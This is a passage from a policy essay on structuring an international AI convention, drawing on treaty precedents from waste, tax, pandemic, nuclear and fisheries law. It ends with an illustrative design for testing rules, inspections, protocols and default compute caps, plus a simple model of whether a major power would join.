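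Their precedent is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which states adopted in March 1989 after companies had dumped toxic waste in poor countries. A country may not let a shipment of hazardous waste leave until the importing country has consented in writing. If a shipment is illegal because of something the exporter did, the exporting country must normally make sure the waste comes back within thirty days. These rules took effect in May 1992, just over three years after adoption, and needed no protocol.

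Some of the matters that Basel left for later took much longer than others. The liability protocol is still not in force. In 1995 the parties adopted an amendment to ban exports of hazardous waste from rich countries to poorer ones, but it took effect only in December 2019, partly because they disagreed for years about how many ratifications it needed. But when they extended the consent rule to mixed and contaminated plastic waste in May 2019, the change applied from January 2021, because they made it by amending the convention's annexes, which did not require ratification. A hybrid convention on AI could tighten its limits just as quickly if it put the numbers in an annex from the start.

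The Basel Convention's main incentive to join is a ban on parties trading hazardous waste with non-parties, but the ban exempts trade under separate agreements with comparable standards. The United States, which signed the convention but never ratified it, uses such agreements to keep trading. An AI convention with a similar exception would put little pressure on a major AI power to join.

The harder problem for AI is finding limits that states already agree on. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and to growing support for some prohibitions. They suggest banning highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, might pursue aims their developers did not intend, or could be misused by almost anyone. But a government can vote for trustworthy AI without accepting any of these bans. AI agents are also commercially useful largely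 because they can plan over long periods, so a ban on such planning would be among the most disputed clauses in the treaty.

A list of required protocols is easier to agree on but achieves less, because it obliges states to negotiate but not to reach agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged its parties since 1970 to negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith, but the five nuclear powers it recognises still have no treaty to give up their weapons. Setting a date for negotiations does help the states that want a protocol, since they no longer have to persuade others to start.

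### Writing the protocols at the same time

The UN is now trying to remove the gap between the stages. *Ad Hoc Committee to Draft Terms of Reference* (2024), from the UN's economic and social department (UN DESA), defines "early protocols" as protocols that states develop simultaneously with the framework convention. According to the United Nations, the General Assembly has told a committee to draft a convention on international tax cooperation and two early protocols. One protocol covers taxes on services sold across borders, including digital services. The other covers the prevention and resolution of tax disputes, a subject governments chose in February 2025, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 6 February 2025* (2025).

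The committee has kept roughly to its timetable. Its leaders published drafts of all three treaties in July 2026, and in August governments negotiated the protocols from a written text for the first time, as Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) reports. Governments are now meeting in Nairobi from 30 November to 10 December with a revised draft of the convention, published on 16 November, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *The UN Tax Convention heads to Nairobi*. The finished texts are due at the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027. IISD's *Midpoint of the UN Tax Convention Negotiations* (2026) says this leaves "no margin for delay".

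If the committee succeeds, states will be able to ratify specific obligations less than three years after its first meeting. The climate regime took more than five years just to get from its convention to the Kyoto Protocol.

The method seems to make the convention harder to write. Delegates already arguing over detailed tax rules look closely at what the general duties might commit them to. Tax Justice Network's *Report of the Fifth Session of negotiations* (2026) records that Germany called the draft convention unacceptable, partly because it did not say exactly what its binding obligations required. Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page of running updates, reports that countries including France, Germany and Switzerland questioned in Nairobi whether the convention needed its own article on exchanging information or preferred to deal with the subject in a protocol.

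States that negotiate a convention and its protocols together still don't have to ratify them all. Under the draft, as under the ozone convention, a state may join the convention without joining any protocol. In August more than a dozen governments, including Singapore, France and Britain, asked for the text to make this option clearer. Tanzania warned that if the protocols, their provisions and even articles of the convention were optional, tax cooperation itself would become optional.

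The Mediterranean states dealt with this problem by adopting their 1976 convention with two protocols and requiring every party to join at least one. If an AI convention offered the same choice, a state could join only the protocol on sharing benefits. The convention would therefore have to require every party to join the protocol that contains the limits.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

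Tying the parts of a treaty together can also delay all of them. The members of the World Health Organization adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to the WHO, but had not finished its annex on sharing pathogens. The annex would have countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. According to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas, the agreement will open for signature only after members adopt the annex. Eighteen months after the agreement was adopted, no country has been able to sign it. Once it opens for signature, it will still need sixty ratifications to take effect.

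The WHO Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) was due in May 2026. On 1 May the negotiators agreed that they needed more time (WHO, 2026), and three weeks later the World Health Assembly gave them another year. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two rival models, one from the African states and one from the EU, which differ over who should hold the samples and data and when a duty to share the benefits begins. A session in September ended without consensus, though *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates said positions were converging. The latest commitment, made on 13 November, is to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026).

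One reasonable argument for the link is that countries that expect to supply pathogens would probably lose bargaining power if rich countries could bring the rest of the agreement into force and then let the annex fail. Countries that want a share of AI's benefits could demand a similar link. But the link also delays duties that few governments dispute.

Amendments to the International Health Regulations, the existing binding rules on disease outbreaks, took effect much faster. The Assembly adopted them in June 2024, and they entered into force on 19 September 2025, less than sixteen months later (WHO, 2025). The process was quick because the amendments bind every member that does not reject them in time. The United States rejected them, but they still took effect elsewhere.

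An AI convention could keep some of the link's bargaining value by setting a release date. If the disputed part were not ready by then, the rest would open for signature without it. The countries that depend on the link would reasonably resist an early date, because their opponents could wait until it passed.

### Votes instead of consensus

A voting rule would have let a majority start negotiations on autonomous weapons in November 2026 despite the Russian and American objections. The tax committee has such a rule. In February 2025 Britain, France, Italy, Malta and the Czech Republic proposed that it decide by consensus, and lost by 98 votes to 42, according to the Center for Economic and Social Rights' *Unpacking the first organizational session of the UNTC*. According to the accounting firm EY (2025), the committee instead agreed to try for consensus first and vote if that fails. A simple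 majority is usually enough, but questions of substance about a protocol need two-thirds.

According to IISD, the official leading the talks on cross-border services repeated in August 2026 that a majority would decide if consensus failed. Some European delegates, who were in the minority, responded by asking for the right to choose which provisions of the protocol would apply to which of their existing tax treaties. A vote can settle the text of a protocol, but outvoted governments may then insist on so many exceptions that it requires little of them.

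They can also leave. According to Eurodad's *United States walks out of UN Tax Convention process* (2025), the United States left the tax talks on the first afternoon, before the vote, saying it objected to the process. The voting rule therefore did not cause it to leave, but a consensus rule might have given it a reason to stay and obstruct.

Governments still disagree about how the parties will make decisions once the tax convention is in force. The August draft lets the parties amend it by a vote as a last resort, but leaves the size of the majority blank. Tax Justice Network reports that Britain wanted consensus, because amendments affect a country's right to tax, while the African Group wanted a simple majority. Brazil pointed out that an amendment binds only the states that accept it. This seems the better argument, and it also applies to protocols, since no state has to join one. Yet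 the draft states that the conference of the parties "may adopt protocols" without specifying how. The 1992 climate convention has the same gap, which its parties have still not filled.

A simple majority of nearly two hundred states would not suit AI limits well either. Countries without AI companies could adopt a protocol that neither the United States nor China would ratify. The original Montreal Protocol addressed a similar problem by allowing a two-thirds vote on adjustments only if the states in favour also accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled substances. An AI convention could set a similar condition based on shares of the world's computing power. The United States has so much computing power that requiring more than half would probably give it a veto. To avoid that, negotiators would have to require the consent of either the United States or China,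 rather than both, and accept that the other might ignore the result.

### Which ratifications, and what happens before them

A treaty can enter into force with few ratifications and still require those of the most important countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed 43, including those of the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, and was in force within two years of opening for signature. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named countries, and it is still not in force because several of them, including the United States, China and India, have not ratified it.

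If a treaty can take effect only after certain named countries ratify it, and each independently has a 90% chance of ratifying, the chance that two both ratify is 81%, while the chance that 44 all do is about 1%. Real decisions are not independent, since one government often waits for another, but each extra name gives another country the power to hold up the treaty. An AI convention could reasonably name the United States and China, and perhaps no one else.

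Provisional application lets states avoid the wait for ratification. Under the 1969 convention on the law of treaties, they can agree to apply all or part of a treaty before it enters into force. Governments applied the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. Provisional application can also bring inspectors in quickly. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, under threat of American air strikes, it agreed to apply the treaty during the month before its membership took effect. Inspectors were in Damascus by 1 October. However, Syria had not declared its whole programme, and inspectors spent years trying to find out what it had hidden.

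A state can normally stop applying a treaty provisionally by giving notice that it does not intend to join. Many governments also cannot apply a treaty that conflicts with domestic law until their parliament has approved it. Governments that provisionally applied the tariff agreement could keep existing laws that broke some of its main rules. Officials have also become cautious because of a case against Russia, which provisionally applied the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos.

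### Limits that apply unless states agree otherwise

Under an ordinary framework convention, states have no specific limits until they agree on a protocol, so an opponent can avoid limits by prolonging the talks. A convention can address this by including a default limit that takes effect on a fixed date unless a protocol has replaced it by then. The Montreal Protocol used this idea for its final cut in CFCs, which would go ahead unless the parties voted to stop it.

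A fisheries agreement on the central Arctic Ocean applies the idea to a whole industry. Nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, signed it with the EU in 2018. They promised not to let their vessels fish commercially in the area's international waters until there were rules for managing the fish stocks. The ban took effect in 2021 for an initial sixteen years and renews for five years at a time unless a party objects. But nobody was fishing there commercially when they signed, so they gave up almost nothing. A default limit on AI would likewise require the smallest sacrifice if it applied only to systems much larger than any that companies had already built.

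The rules on mining the deep seabed contain the opposite default. Under a 1994 agreement, a country that wants to sponsor mining can require the International Seabed Authority to finish its mining rules within two years. If the Authority misses the deadline, it must still consider the application. Nauru used this clause in June 2021, and two years later the rules were not ready. Opponents of mining had a strong reason to finish them, since the default favoured the miners, but the deadline alone did not bring agreement. In 2025 the company that Nauru had sponsored applied for a permit from the United States, which is not a party to the law of the sea convention. A company restrained by default limits in an AI treaty could likewise seek permission from a government outside it.

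### What the evidence says about enforcement

Bringing limits forward is useful only if states then comply. The largest study of whether treaties work, by Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. The team searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records, according to the project leader's account for Democracy Without Borders. They found 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and combined the 82 better ones in a statistical analysis.

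Only treaties on trade and finance consistently did what states intended. In other fields, including the environment, human rights and security, enforcement was the only design choice that seemed able to help. A policy brief by Poirier and Hoffman, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, says only that enforcement mechanisms "could" make such treaties more effective. Enforcement is also a broad term, and the published plan for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, lists "naming and shaming" as well as legal penalties and fines.

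This fits Downs's finding that agreements with stronger enforcement were deeper, and it has the same weakness. States may accept enforcement mainly where they already expect to comply, in which case researchers would be crediting enforcement for the effects of the states' willingness. Such a study also depends on what researchers have been able to measure, and the main success of a security treaty may be preventing a war or a weapon, which is very hard to count.

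Villalobos and Maas cite the study as evidence that economic incentives make treaties more effective, but it supports them only in part. The success of trade treaties does not show that adding trade benefits to a safety treaty would make it work. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* gives a reason for doubt. Trade rules rest on an exchange of concessions, and a member that breaks its commitments can face a claim from another member. Disarmament treaties rely more on independent inspection, because every state has an interest in whether any single state complies. A dangerous AI system could likewise harm countries that have no dealings with the one that built it, so an AI convention would probably need inspectors as well as trade measures.

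### An outline for AI

The outline below combines these devices. Its numbers are only illustrations.

| Part | Rule | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate limit | Nobody may use or release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until outside evaluators have tested it for help with weapons of mass harm and for escaping human control | Provisionally from signature |
| Inspection duty | Each party admits international inspectors at 14 days' notice to check training records and confirm that evaluators tested the model now in use | Provisionally from signature |
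| Safety protocol | Limits on developing models, according to their risk | Adoption due two years after the convention |
| Benefits protocol | Access to AI tools, skills and computing power, only for parties to the safety protocol | Adoption due on the same date |
| Default rule | No training run more than 100 times larger than the largest one at the convention's adoption, for any party outside the safety protocol | Three years after the convention's adoption, if the United States and China are both parties |

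The convention would enter into force after twenty ratifications. If consensus failed, two-thirds of the parties could adopt a protocol. The deadlines would run from adoption, so slow ratification would not postpone them.

The immediate limit is deliberately modest, with a high threshold that affects few companies. Scholefield and colleagues note that the Biden administration used 10²⁶ operations as the threshold for a reporting rule, since revoked, while most treaty proposals would start much lower. The parties could review the threshold every year, as one of those proposals suggests, and change it through an annex. A breach would be easy to establish, since it would only require showing that the tests had not taken place before someone used the model.

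But the rule only requires that a model be tested, whatever the result. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti, who observes that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He suggests working backwards from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. The safety protocol would have to define what counts as convincing, because until states agreed on that, a company could use a model with alarming results and still comply.

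Provisional application makes the testing rule much more likely to take effect before a dangerous capability appears. Suppose that the convention takes seventeen months to negotiate, as the climate convention did, and that the median time until such a capability is two years. If states apply the testing rule as soon as they adopt and sign the convention, it has a 61% chance of being in time. If they wait for ratification at the climate convention's pace, the chance falls to 32%. The default rule, which takes effect three years after adoption, has a 22% chance. All three figures assume that states agree on the convention.

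The level of the default matters as much as its date. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they will be 64 times larger after three years, and companies will reach the cap about four months after it takes effect. With a cap of ten times, companies would pass the limit after twenty months and have to go back to smaller runs when it took effect, so their governments would fight the clause harder.

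### If a major state blocks the protocol

A major AI power that joins the convention and then opposes the safety protocol cannot stop the other parties from adopting it by a two-thirds vote. If it refuses to join the protocol, it remains under the default cap, which it accepted when it ratified the convention. It therefore gains from refusing only if the cap burdens it less than the protocol would.

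A party could also withdraw, but a four-year bar on giving notice, like the ozone convention's, would keep it in the convention until after the default took effect. If it broke the cap anyway, inspectors could report the breach and the other parties could restrict its access to their markets and chips, but nobody could force it to stop.

Other states may prefer the default to a negotiated protocol. A country whose companies are behind may like a cap that holds back only the leaders, and a country with no AI industry may not mind it. Under a consensus rule, either could block the protocol to get the default. This is another reason to let the parties adopt protocols by vote.

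### If a major state refuses to join

A government that sees all this coming may stay out. Let P be the cost to it of the safety protocol, D the cost of the default, S the cost of staying outside the convention, and p the chance that the others adopt a protocol in time for it to join. Once it is a member, it will prefer the protocol if D is greater than P. But it will become a member only if

pP + (1 − p)D < S

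If P is 4, S is 6 and p is one-half, D has to be more than 4 and less than 8. A weaker default would not lead the state to accept the protocol, and a stronger one would lead it to stay out of the convention. If S is only 3, no default works, because staying outside would burden the state less than even the protocol would.

For the United States, S may well be low. It has the leading companies and much of the chip industry, and it showed in the shipping talks that it is willing to threaten tariffs against countries that support rules it opposes. A treaty containing a default cap would also almost certainly need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. S might be higher for China, which depends more on foreign chips and equipment, but only if the countries that supply them joined and enforced the rules.

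If the United States stayed out, the default would never take effect, since it requires both main AI powers to join. That condition keeps the other members from having to cap their own companies while the leading ones remain uncapped. The testing rule and the inspections would still apply among the members. Members could also bar untested models from their markets, so an American company that wanted to sell there would have to give evaluators access to its models. They could not control what the company did with a model inside its own laboratories.

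The members could offer to drop the default to bring the United States in. They would keep the testing rule and gain inspections in the country with the most advanced models, which might justify the concession. But a state that opposed the safety protocol could then stay out of it without losing anything, as it can under an ordinary framework convention.
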